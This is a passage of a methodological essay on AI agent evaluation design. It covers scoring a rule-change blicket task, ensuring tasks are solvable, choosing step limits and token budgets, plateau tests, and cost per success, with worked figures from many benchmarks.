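Their definition is also flawed because it counts how often the machine lit up, while an agent learns of the change when the machine stays dark. If an agent sees A and B fail after the change and never lights the machine again, it still has exactly N activations and counts as trapped, even though it saw the evidence. This seems to have happened at least twice with N = 5. The monitored agent failed eight episodes, all classed as exactly-N, but its monitor had correctly detected the change in two of them. Some of the graph agent's 14 trapped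 episodes may also have been real failures to revise an answer. An evaluator should instead count the observations that contradict the old rule.

Scoring rules for people make a similar distinction. *The Negative Impact of Noise on Adolescents' Executive Function*, which used the card-sorting test, counted errors that followed the old rule as failures to adapt, except for the first error after a rule change, because participants learn of the change from that error.

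### Moving the switch from three activations to five

The sixth run tested N = 5 alongside N = 3, with the easy second rule and 50 episodes per agent. The table shows the results for N = 5.

| Agent | Rule never changed (all right) | Exactly N (all wrong) | Reasoning-eligible (all right) | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 47 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| Graph | 41 | 5 | 4 | 90% |
| Monitored | 23 | 8 | 19 | 84% |

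With N = 3 in the same run, the raw scores had been 90%, 82% and 88%. Moving the switch to N = 5 put the bare agent clearly ahead of the monitored one (p ≈ 0.006), even though the monitored agent had found the new rule in 19 episodes and the bare agent in only 3. The bare agent rarely lit the machine more than four times before answering, so it almost never met the difficulty the condition was meant to add, and raw accuracy rewarded agents for stopping early.

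The monitors, or the notices they add, may simply make the agent explore for longer. Alderete and colleagues argue that the monitors help by detecting the change and keeping the agent from answering too soon. But the monitored agent reached the fifth activation in 27 episodes, compared with 9 for the graph agent, and there was no change to detect before then. A control agent that received equally frequent but neutral reminders to keep testing would help to separate these explanations.

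A pilot should therefore keep the rule fixed and record how many times each agent lights the machine before answering. If most agents stop after three or four activations, changing the rule at the fifth will test few of them. Changing it at the third will test more, but will trap any agent that habitually stops there. Varying N, the activation at which the rule changes, between episodes would keep one stopping habit from deciding an agent's whole score, although some episodes would still trap the agent.

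### The chance and order conditions

In the chance condition, the bare and graph agents each scored 76.7% and the monitored agent scored 73.3%. These scores are well within the range where a single pass or fail is informative about an agent's ability. The condition still did not separate the agents, either because they were about equally good at it or because the sample was too small. With 30 episodes per agent, the difference between two agents' scores is uncertain by roughly 22 percentage points either way.

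The monitor for chance fired in 77% of these episodes, so the agents often received a notice that the machine might be unreliable. The right pair fails to light the machine on a single try 30% of the time, but it fails three times in a row less than 3% of the time. In the new stage, the agent was told to repeat the same combination and estimate how often it worked, but accuracy did not improve. Alderete and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of a structured way to add up evidence and decide when they had enough, which would limit how much the notice could help them.

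In the order condition, the number of possibilities grows much faster than in the standard task. The number of ways to place one or more of *n* objects in order is the sum of n!/(n − k)! over *k* from 1 to *n*. With three objects, there are 3 ways to place one, 6 to place two and 6 to place all three, or 15 in total.

| Objects | Non-empty sets | Ordered placements | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
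| 3 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 31 | 325 | 20 |

Each added object roughly doubles the number of sets but multiplies the number of ordered placements by four or five. If an agent has to search every placement, one extra object could take it from easy success to near-certain failure, leaving no intermediate difficulty at which to compare agents. An agent that suspects the rule involves an ordered pair has only 20 pairs to try, even with five objects. The range of object counts useful for comparing agents therefore depends partly on whether they think of the right kind of rule.

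Alderete and colleagues write that agents solve the order condition trivially with few objects and cannot solve it with more, with no stable range in between. But their agents did better with five objects than with four. In the third run, with five objects and 75 steps, the agents were at the ceiling. In a later run, with four objects and 100 steps, the bare agent scored 20% and the monitored agent 30%. If two objects matter, as in the paper's example, trying every ordered pair takes about 80 moves with five objects and 48 with four, so the later run should have been easier. The researchers do not explain the reversal. They revised the benchmark between runs, and the order rule may have changed too, so these two results cannot show how object count affects difficulty.

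The later run was also too small to compare the agents, which had 6 and 9 successes in 30 episodes each. The reported p-value of 0.276 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.55. An evaluator would need nearly 300 episodes per agent to detect a true difference between 20% and 30% four times out of five. Scores of 20% to 30% are low but some way above the floor, so running more episodes might have been as useful as redesigning the task. In other runs the researchers tried different budgets, one of which reversed the monitored agent's advantage. They later redesigned the context graph four times without reliable gains on order or chance.

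### Checking that agents can avoid every failure

A task can also stop being useful because it becomes impossible. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models on a river-crossing puzzle. Pairs of people, each an actor and a talent agent, must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's talent agent unless their own is there too. The researchers added pairs but kept the boat at three places, and the models failed. With a boat that size, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs.

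Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-place boat but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-place boat. Those puzzles were hard because the constraints left few valid routes, and the hardest solvable puzzles were right next to the impossible ones. Shojaee and colleagues replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. That defends part of their finding, but their scores for six or more pairs still don't measure ability.

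Evaluators can catch impossible tasks in advance. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on changing websites, includes a task only if at least one working solution exists under all six of its conditions. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which places an agent in a simulated office, also tests the grader. For every task, a reference solution must pass all the checks, and about seven deliberately wrong solutions must each fail the checks written for them.

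These checks would not reveal the exactly-N trap, because an agent that continues can solve the changed-rule task. The failure is unavoidable only in particular episodes, so the evaluator must also inspect each run. Barres and colleagues count a failure only if the agent could have known what was expected and the run put it in the intended situation, and they discard runs in which scripted events did not happen as planned. An agent that answers after exactly N activations without seeing a contrary result could not have known what was expected, so its failure would not count.

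Preventing such episodes would be better than discarding them. The environment could answer every first submission with a request for a few more tests, whether or not the rule had changed, so that the request wouldn't reveal a change. Agents would then see some evidence of the change before giving their final answer. Because they could no longer stop early, the evaluator should also record their first answer.

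Alternatively, the evaluator could use the method of Liu and Qian, who restored the same state and history for both versions of their model and let each one continue. In the blicket task, the evaluator could prepare a record in which A and B light the machine three times and then fail, and give all three agents this record and the same number of remaining steps. This would measure how well each agent revises its answer, without the selection that occurs when only some episodes reach that point. The evaluator would still need ordinary episodes to measure how often each agent gets that far unaided.

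### Adding intermediate feedback

If a condition goes straight from trivial to impossible, more informative feedback can create useful settings in between. Alderete and colleagues suggest a partial activation signal for the order condition, such as a dim glow when the right objects are present in the wrong order. An agent could then use the simple routine to find the objects in at most 10 tests and try the pair in both orders, without having to discover the objects and their order at once.

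*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, keeping the number of hidden constraints at three and increasing the number of candidates from 9 to 60. With yes-or-no feedback, a blind search's success rate fell from 100% to 74%, and the average number of attempts rose from 9 to 51. With feedback that identified the constraints, success stayed at 99–100%, and attempts rose only from 4 to 18. The richer feedback made the task easier at every size, so much so that success rates barely varied. An evaluator who adds a signal to the order condition could also make the task too easy and return success rates to the ceiling.

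Models do not always make good use of extra information either. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking got its best result, solving 68% of puzzles, with one style of prompt and the most suggestive feedback. With another prompt style, its score fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. In one *EvoBelief* environment, an agent unlocks a door on its fifteenth step, sees that the door is unlocked but still closed, and spends its remaining steps trying to walk through it.

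A dim glow would also change what the order condition tests, because the agent would learn from it that something besides the choice of objects matters. Evaluators should pilot the task with and without the signal and report the two versions separately. If scores rise only with the signal, the agents could carry out the search but had not thought to consider order. If scores stay low with the signal, the agents may be unable to use the information, or the step budget may be too small for the tests they need.

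## Setting a step limit that binds without cutting off sound strategies

If a step limit is too low, it fails agents that were on their way to a correct answer. If it is too high, agents may succeed by trying everything, and hopeless runs cost more than they need to. To find a limit in between, an evaluator can work out the shortest solution, estimate how many steps a careful but imperfect agent would need, and set the limit above that estimate. The evaluator can then run a pilot to see how many episodes hit the limit.

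### From the shortest solution to a limit

For the standard blicket task with five objects, the simple routine takes at most 22 moves, plus one action to submit the answer. A real agent will repeat some tests and run other uninformative ones. Dong and colleagues measured this waste in EpiBench by dividing the number of tool calls each successful agent made in an episode by the fewest that would solve it. The average ratio was 1.01 for human experts, 1.30 for GPT-5.2 and 3.07 for Grok-4.1. If the same ratios held on the blicket task, the 23 actions would become about 30 for an agent like GPT-5.2 and about 70 for one like Grok-4.1.

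These ratios are probably too low. They cover only successful episodes, and agents had 10 steps per question by default, so episodes that needed many more steps failed and were left out of the average. An evaluator who estimates a ratio this way should set a generous step limit in the pilot.

If tasks differ a lot in length, a shared limit should be based on the longest ones. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for computers and phones, gives a limit of 150 steps for AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. One of the harder tasks needs about 60 steps even when done well, and the limit is about 2.5 times that. Alternatively, the evaluator can set each task's limit as a multiple of the number of steps in its shortest solution.

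### Whether 75 steps rules out trying every combination

A short calculation contradicts Alderete and colleagues' claim that their 75-step limit meets their goal of allowing disciplined exploration of five objects but not a test of every combination.

Each action adds or removes one object and shows the agent the result, so the agent can test a new set with every action. With three objects, it could test A, AB, B, BC, ABC, AC and then C, which covers every set except the empty one in seven actions. This order is a Gray code, and one exists for any number of objects. With five objects, an agent that starts from an empty machine can visit all 32 sets in 31 actions. Only an agent that clears the machine before building each new set would run out of steps, since it would need 155 actions.

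| Objects | Simple routine | Every set, changing one object at a time | Every set, rebuilt from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 60 |
| 5 | 22 | 31 | 155 |
| 8 | 37 | 255 | 2,040 |

With three or four objects, trying every set takes fewer moves than the simple routine. With five, it takes only nine more, so any limit that gives a careful agent some slack also lets an agent try every set. Eight objects would leave plenty of room for a limit between the two. An evaluator who wants the limit to exclude brute force should check this gap before choosing the number of objects.

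When the rule changes midway, the agent needs a second pass through the sets, because the results of the first pass mix the two rules. If the first rule needs A and B, 8 of the 32 sets light the machine, so a change after the third activation always comes during the first pass. The agent can then empty the machine in one move and go through all the sets again under the new rule. Including the answer, this takes 31 + 1 + 31 + 1 = 64 actions, which fits within 75 steps.

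An agent that completes the simple routine, clears the machine and repeats the routine needs at most 49 actions. A limit of 75 allows about 50% more, which is reasonable room for wasted moves. The limit is therefore easy to defend as one that doesn't cut off careful work. It is not as easy to defend as one that prevents exhaustive search, except in the order condition, where five objects allow 325 ordered placements.

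The published descriptions of the limit also conflict. Alderete and colleagues give 50 steps for three objects and 75 for five in one place, but 50 for the standard conditions and 75 for the extended ones in another. The limit for five objects under the standard conditions could therefore be 75 or 50. All the agents scored 100% there, so this is unlikely to have affected the results, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which limit to use. In the order condition only, the researchers also compared 75 steps with 100 and with 125, where the monitored agent lost its advantage. Judging by the numbering of the runs, they did this after the main experiments at 75 steps.

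### What happened when the limit fell to 50

Alderete and colleagues tested a lower step limit in the changed-rule condition, using the hard second rule. They ran 25 episodes per agent at 50 steps, for the bare and monitored agents, and compared them with the 50 episodes per agent at 75 steps.

| Agent | Measure | 75 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Raw accuracy | 70% (35/50) | 68% (17/25) |
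| Monitored | Raw accuracy | 90% (45/50) | 72% (18/25) |
| Bare | Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 73% (22/30) | 80% (12/15) |
| Monitored | Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 95% (41/43) | 90% (18/20) |

The monitored agent's lead in raw accuracy shrank from 20 points to 4, while accuracy among the episodes that continued past the rule change stayed nearly the same. The researchers attribute the drop to the exactly-N trap, which the monitored agent fell into in 16% of episodes, up from 6%. They think the lower limit left the monitor less time to detect the change before the agent answered.

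This explanation has a gap, because the instructions that Alderete and colleagues publish do not mention a step limit. An agent that doesn't know the limit and answers on step 30 would do so whether the limit was 50 or 75. The lower limit can only affect episodes that would have run past 50 steps, and it does so by stopping the agent, not by making it answer early. The explanation could still be right if the environment's messages include the number of steps remaining, which anyone with the logs could check.

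Chance could also account for much of the change. The monitored agent's drop from 90% to 72% has a p-value of about 0.09, and the 16-point fall in its lead has a standard error of about 15 points. One of its seven failures at 50 steps belongs to neither the exactly-N group nor the reasoning-eligible group. In that run, the agent may have run out of steps before lighting the machine three times.

The 75-step limit can't have affected scores much, although Alderete and colleagues describe it as binding. The agents didn't know about the limit, and across the three agents and 150 episodes with the hard second rule, only one episode, by the graph agent, ended because the agent ran out of steps.

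A team in this position can study lower limits without running more episodes, as long as the agents don't know the limit. To see the effect of a 50-step limit, the team can take the logs from the runs with a 75-step limit, mark every episode that lasted more than 50 steps as unfinished, and recalculate the scores. This also avoids the sampling noise from comparing two separate sets of episodes.

### What the logs cannot show about higher limits

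The same method cannot estimate the effect of a higher limit, because the logs stop at the current one. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip across several sites, with a limit of 100 steps. The share of tasks that each agent had completed perfectly rose steadily between about 20 and 70 steps and began to flatten after about 80, but Claude Opus 4.6 had hit the limit on 39% of the tasks. When the researchers raised the limit to 200, Claude completed tasks at a much higher rate. The extra steps did not help Qwen 3.5 in the same way, so the lower limit had hidden part of the difference between the two models.

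*Odysseys* casts some doubt on a conclusion in *CyberGym* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With a limit of 100 steps, most of Claude Sonnet 4's successes came between steps 20 and 80, and nearly half of all runs failed near the limit. *CyberGym* presents this as evidence that 100 steps is a good compromise, since most solvable problems are finished by then. That may be true, but *Odysseys* reported a similar pattern before its limit was doubled. Longer runs would be needed to find out whether the agent could solve the unfinished problems with more steps.

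Raising EpiBench's limit above 10 tool calls had little effect on success or on the share of runs that hit the limit. Extra calls had therefore helped only when they let runs finish that would otherwise have been cut off. Ten calls was a sensible limit for the agents tested, although less efficient agents might need more.

*Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) found no such levelling off in tests of two simulated robots that must each find food among obstacles. Small neural networks control the robots, and the same trained networks ran for 300 episodes under each limit.

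| Robot | Success at 2,000 physics steps | Success at 6,000 physics steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15.7% | 52.7% |
| B | 21.0% | 72.7% |

Success rose roughly linearly, by 8 to 17 points per additional 1,000 steps, and had not levelled off at 6,000. The gap between the robots also grew from about 5 points to 20, so most of the difference between them was not visible at the shortest limit. Montes-Gonzalez used 6,000 steps for the other experiments because it gave the highest success rates, and acknowledges that the robots might do better with more. At 240 physics steps per second, 2,000 steps last about 8.3 seconds, in which a robot with a top speed of 0.15 metres per second can cover at most 1.25 metres. An evaluator who knows the distance to the food can therefore calculate in advance when a limit is far too short.

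The robots cannot submit a wrong answer or give up, so a failed episode runs until time is up. Their limit-hit rate is therefore the same as their failure rate, and it does not show whether more time would help. The limit-hit rate is more informative for agents that can answer or stop early, because only the runs that hit the limit might change if it were higher.

### Rerunning only the episodes that hit the limit

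Repeating a whole evaluation at a higher limit can be slow and expensive. In *Odysseys*, one 100-step run of Opus 4.6 takes about 30 minutes and costs $2.50. But if the agent doesn't know the limit, raising it should change only the runs that reached the old one, so the evaluator doesn't need to repeat the others.

*Reason-Plan-ReAct* (2025) uses this approach to compare two agent designs on business questions. The standard agent had 20 steps, while the new design, which splits the work between a planner and an executor, could use up to 100. The researchers took the questions that the new design had solved but the standard agent had run out of steps on, and reran the standard agent on them with 100 steps. In many of these reruns, the agent still went wrong or hit the new limit. Choosing questions that another agent had solved was sensible because it ensured that they were solvable.

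A rerun at a higher limit also gives the agent a second attempt, and some second attempts would succeed even at the old limit. To avoid crediting those successes to the extra steps, the evaluator should save the state of each run when it reaches the limit and let the agent continue from there. If that isn't possible, rerunning the same tasks at both limits gives a fair comparison.

A run can hit the step limit and still succeed. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports 40 runs of an automated research system, three of which reached their step limits. One got full marks because it had finished the research and was only checking its work when it was stopped. Another spent many of its 75 steps on recurring software errors and got only two-thirds of the marks. More steps might not have helped unless it changed its approach.

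### Why one agent's step can be worth several of another's

Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software, now have much higher step limits than the blicket agents. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100 steps per task on the original OSWorld benchmark of desktop tasks and 500 on its successor. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take more than 250 steps on average on the new tasks, compared with fewer than 30 on the original ones. The limits are therefore more than three times the average length on the original tasks and less than twice the average on the new ones.

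The same step limit can be loose for one agent and tight for another. On the original OSWorld, Wang and colleagues compared two interfaces through which models control a computer, one new and one existing. With the new interface, GPT-5.4 took 30% fewer steps per task and Gemini 3.8 Flash took 17% fewer, while Claude Opus 5.5 took about the same number. The new interface therefore gave GPT-5.4 much more room under the same 100-step limit but made little difference to Claude.

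Step limits are hard to set partly because a step has no fixed size. In the blicket task, every step moves one object or submits an answer, so the same limit allows every agent the same number of tests. But many computer-use agents can send several actions at once, such as clicking on a field, typing a word and pressing enter. In *Odysseys*, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per call to the model and once sent 24 together, whereas Opus 4.6 always sent one. If each call counts as a step, a limit of 100 lets GPT-5.4 take about 200 actions and Opus only 100. Counting actions instead would remove that advantage, but it would also hide the fact that GPT-5.4 needs fewer calls and less time for the same work.

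Models differ in how many actions they send per call, even with the same interface. With the new interface in *Hybrid Computer Use*, 58% of Claude's calls that acted on the desktop contained at least two actions, compared with 11% to 21% for the other three models. An agent that sends many actions together may use fewer steps, but it sees fewer intermediate results and so may notice mistakes later.

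Some harnesses count many steps as one. *PAST-Bench* (2026) compares several ready-made agents running on the same model, with an outer limit of 25 turns. Each turn can contain the agent's entire internal loop, which may run for up to 30 rounds in one agent and 50 in another. A third agent has no stated limit on rounds but stops after 20 minutes, while the others have a 5-minute limit. The same 25-turn limit therefore allows some agents to do more work than others. In *Surfer 2*, when an agent reaches the 100-step limit on OSWorld, the harness clears its memory and lets it continue the episode from the same screen.

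Models also differ in how many steps they take when steps are counted the same way. *AgentCompass* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) counts each model reply, together with any tool use and its result, as one step. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 30 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 76, and GLM-5.2, which scored highest of the seven models tested, averaged 68. A limit of 50 steps would have left most of Claude's runs unaffected but could have cut off many of GLM-5.2's.

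### Which figures to report

An evaluator should say what counts as a step, whether the agent knows the limit, and what happens when the agent reaches it. If agents can combine actions, the report should give both the number of model calls and the number of actions. It should also give any time limit, because a slow model may reach that before the step limit. On the original OSWorld, Wang and colleagues also stopped tasks after 30 minutes. GPT-5.4 took about 12 seconds per step, so it would normally have reached 100 steps in about 20 minutes, but a model that took 20 seconds per step would have run out of time after 90 steps.

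An evaluation report should give the share of runs that hit the step limit separately for each agent, because an average over all agents can hide a limit that affects only one of them. It also helps to show how many of those runs succeeded anyway. The report should give step counts separately for successes and failures, ideally as a median and a 90th percentile, since a few very long runs can distort a mean.

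If successes finish well below the limit and few failures reach it, raising the limit will probably change little. If many successes finish just below it, the limit is almost certainly too low, because similar but slightly slower runs would have failed. The results are hardest to interpret when most successes come early but many failures reach the limit, as in *CyberGym* and *Odysseys*. In that case, the evaluator should continue a sample of the unfinished runs to perhaps twice the limit before deciding whether to raise it. If one agent gains much more than another from the extra steps, the original limit was affecting the comparison, and the evaluator should raise it for both.

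## Setting token budgets for long tasks

A token budget suits long tasks better than a step limit because it also covers the reasoning between actions. However, a model rereads its context (the conversation so far) at every turn, and McFadyen and colleagues count this rereading in their totals. If the context grows by 4,000 tokens per turn, it holds 128,000 tokens after 32 turns, but the model has read about 2.1 million in total.

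Token use is also a poor guide to time. *DecompGym* (2026), which tests agents on designing algorithms, reports a rank correlation of only 0.47 between average working time and average token use across 11 models. GPT-6 Luna finished in under a minute on average but used about 200,000 tokens, more than three times as many as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was even faster. Providers also define cached and reasoning tokens differently, so an evaluator who gives agents the same token budget should report time and cost as well.

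### Building a score curve from one set of runs

An evaluator does not need separate runs for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues let each run continue towards a high cap and recorded its best score, *s*, and the number of tokens, κ, it had used when it first reached that score. At a budget of *t* tokens, the run's score is

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The score curve is the average of S(t) over all runs, so one set of runs gives the score at every budget up to the token cap. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three runs first succeed at 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens, and two never do. The score is 0% for budgets below 0.4 million tokens, 20% from 0.4 million, 40% from 3 million, and 60% from 8 million up to the cap.

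A curve built this way can never fall, because a run that has succeeded once always counts as a success. If an agent submits the right answer after 3 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one after 5 million, the run still counts as a success at 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters in runs where agents received no feedback. When they counted only the first or only the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models reached a correct answer and then changed it. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

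How to score a run depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. An attacker can see that an exploit works, so a run should count as a success from the first working exploit onward. A patient who receives several different answers can't tell which one to trust, so an evaluator of medical agents should score the latest answer at each budget. Evaluators can use the same logs to plot both scores against token budget. The gap between the two curves is the share of runs in which the agent found a right answer and then abandoned it.

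As with step limits, evaluators can use long runs to estimate performance at lower token budgets only if the agents don't know their limit. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, would ideally tell agents the limit, but notes that it is unclear how much knowing it changes the way they work. An evaluator who does tell them should check these estimates with fresh runs at one or two lower budgets.

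### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on its submissions and five without. All the models used the same harness, which replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary once the context passed 130,000 tokens. The researchers also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to 12.

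| Benchmark | Content | Typical published budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain beyond the typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
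| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 short hacking challenges | not compared | 50 million | not compared |
| The Last Ones | Simulated network attack | not compared | 100 million | not compared |

Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the largest one. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were large on average but uneven, with a reported spread of 10 to 11 points around each average. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 tasks.

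Agents could submit again after a wrong answer, and this raised scores on all five main benchmarks. In the runs with feedback, the harness showed the agent whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. In the other runs, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. The table shows how much the success rate rose from the first submission to the last, and how many of the runs without feedback used all their tokens. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores at least about the median.

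| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Runs without feedback that used the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 2% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 34% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 8% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 0% |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The gains without feedback come partly from the scoring, since each extra answer is another chance to be right and a later wrong answer doesn't lower the score.

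On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, agents achieved 90% of the gain from resubmitting within three or four submissions, compared with 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most agents on SWE-Bench Pro had made their useful attempts well before using 16 million tokens, which explains why resubmitting can improve results there but raising the cap above that level does not.

The last column also affects how to interpret the flat result on HealthBench. The harness ended a run when another model judged that the agent had submitted the same answer three or more times in a row. On HealthBench, this rule ended every run without feedback and nearly every run with feedback. The agents almost never used their full budget of 10 million tokens, so raising it would change little. The flat curve could reflect a limit of the models or a harness that gave them no productive way to continue.

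Published scores often lack the details needed to make such distinctions. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not state how many submissions they allowed.

### Why AISI reports gains of about 25%

AISI, which ran the study, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This summary seems to contradict the study's software results.

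Most of the difference comes from where each measurement starts. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench is measured from 7.3 million tokens, by which point agents had already made most of the progress that AISI counts. On SWE-Bench Pro, one range ends at 10 million tokens and the other begins at 16 million. Both sets of figures fit a curve that climbs steeply up to several million tokens and slowly afterwards.

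The units probably differ too. AISI does not state whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase, but its figure of about 22% for mathematics and academic tasks appears to be relative. The models gained 11.7 points on FrontierMath between 1 million and 10 million tokens, reaching 62.5%. This implies a score of about 50.8% at 1 million and a relative increase of 23%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models could not have gained 22 points between 1 million and 5 million tokens, because they gained only 11.9 points in total from 64,000 tokens upwards. If the 25% for software is also relative, it would amount to about 13 points on TerminalBench.

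Evaluators who report a gain from extra tokens should give the scores at both budgets. Otherwise, they could report the gain from the same curve as either "about 25%" or "about 1 point".

### Testing whether a curve has flattened

To decide whether a cap was high enough, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising when the budget ends. They take the gain over the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase:

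g = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀(2).

Suppose an agent scores 60.5% at 5 million tokens and 62.0% at its cap of 10 million. The last doubling added 1.5 points, and log₁₀(2) is about 0.301, so the score is rising by about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if this rate is below 1 point, which is a gain of less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling, so this curve is still rising.

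By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. The average gain beyond the typical budget was only 1.3 points because the budget grew by just 37%, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. That is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, compared with about 12 on FrontierMath, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. TerminalBench is therefore one of the benchmarks where a much larger budget might be worthwhile.

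All ten models were also still improving on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, two of the five models had levelled off by 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

In a small sample, a single late success can be enough to cross the threshold. With 12 FrontierMath tasks and five runs of each, one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget, so the curve counts as rising. On TerminalBench, with 430 runs per model and feedback condition, crossing the threshold takes two late successes. Evaluators should therefore report the number of late successes alongside the rate.

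A rise near the cap can also mislead if agents know that their tokens are running out, because they may rush to submit many answers at the end. METR (2026) was concerned that the curve had not levelled off when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness. It repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget, and the result barely changed. The plateau test would have required a larger budget here, and only the longer runs could show that it made little difference.

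*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tasks at a series of budgets and defines the plateau as the first budget after which the average gain from moving to the next budget is no longer significantly above zero. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the gains were significant up to a context of 112,000 tokens, but the gain from 112,000 to 128,000 was not.

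This definition has the opposite weakness, because a small sample makes a plateau appear too soon. The search test used 189 tasks. If a fifth of them changed between right and wrong from one budget to the next, a gain would have to be at least about 5 points to count as significant. An evaluator could miss a 3-point rise at each of four steps, or 12 points in total. Reporting the estimated gain with its margin of error is safer than declaring a plateau from either test alone.

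### Choosing a budget by cost per success

Evaluators can also weigh the extra successes against their cost. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the security company Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The following invented example uses 100 runs at $1 per million tokens, and each run stops when it succeeds or reaches the token cap.

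| Token cap | Successes (of 100) | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | $99 | $49.50 |
| 5 million | 40 | $415 | $10.38 |
| 10 million | 50 | $690 | $13.80 |
| 50 million | 60 | $2,490 | $41.50 |

With a cap of 1 million tokens, the evaluator pays for 98 failures, many of which were on their way to a correct answer. Raising the cap to 5 million lets 38 more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Beyond 5 million, most of the remaining runs have gone wrong in ways that more tokens will not fix, but each keeps costing money until it reaches the cap. The average cost per success rises once an additional success costs more than the average so far. The ten successes between 5 and 10 million tokens cost $27.50 each, and the ten between 10 and 50 million cost $180 each.

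Real curves on difficult tasks had the same shape in both AISI's and Irregular's tests. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Each further point therefore takes about twice as many tokens after each doubling, so the number of tokens used per success must eventually rise.

AISI suggests looking for the lowest point of this curve to avoid overspending. This is reasonable for a company deciding how long to let an agent work before starting again, but it gives the wrong budget for finding an agent's limit. In the example, the curve is lowest at a cap of 5 million tokens, where the agent solves 40% of the tasks, but it can solve 60% with a larger budget. In AISI's own tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Someone assessing a dangerous capability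 needs to know about those tasks, even if each success is expensive.

A single long run often costs little. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The total cost is higher because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. An evaluator can limit this cost by first trying a high cap on a small sample of tasks, then using it more widely only if some runs succeed late.

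### Why a fixed cap removes the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens grew roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if b is 1, and about five times as many if b is 0.7. A single cap for all tasks therefore gives short tasks more tokens than they need, while long ones run out. The comparison used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, so a typical run would need more.

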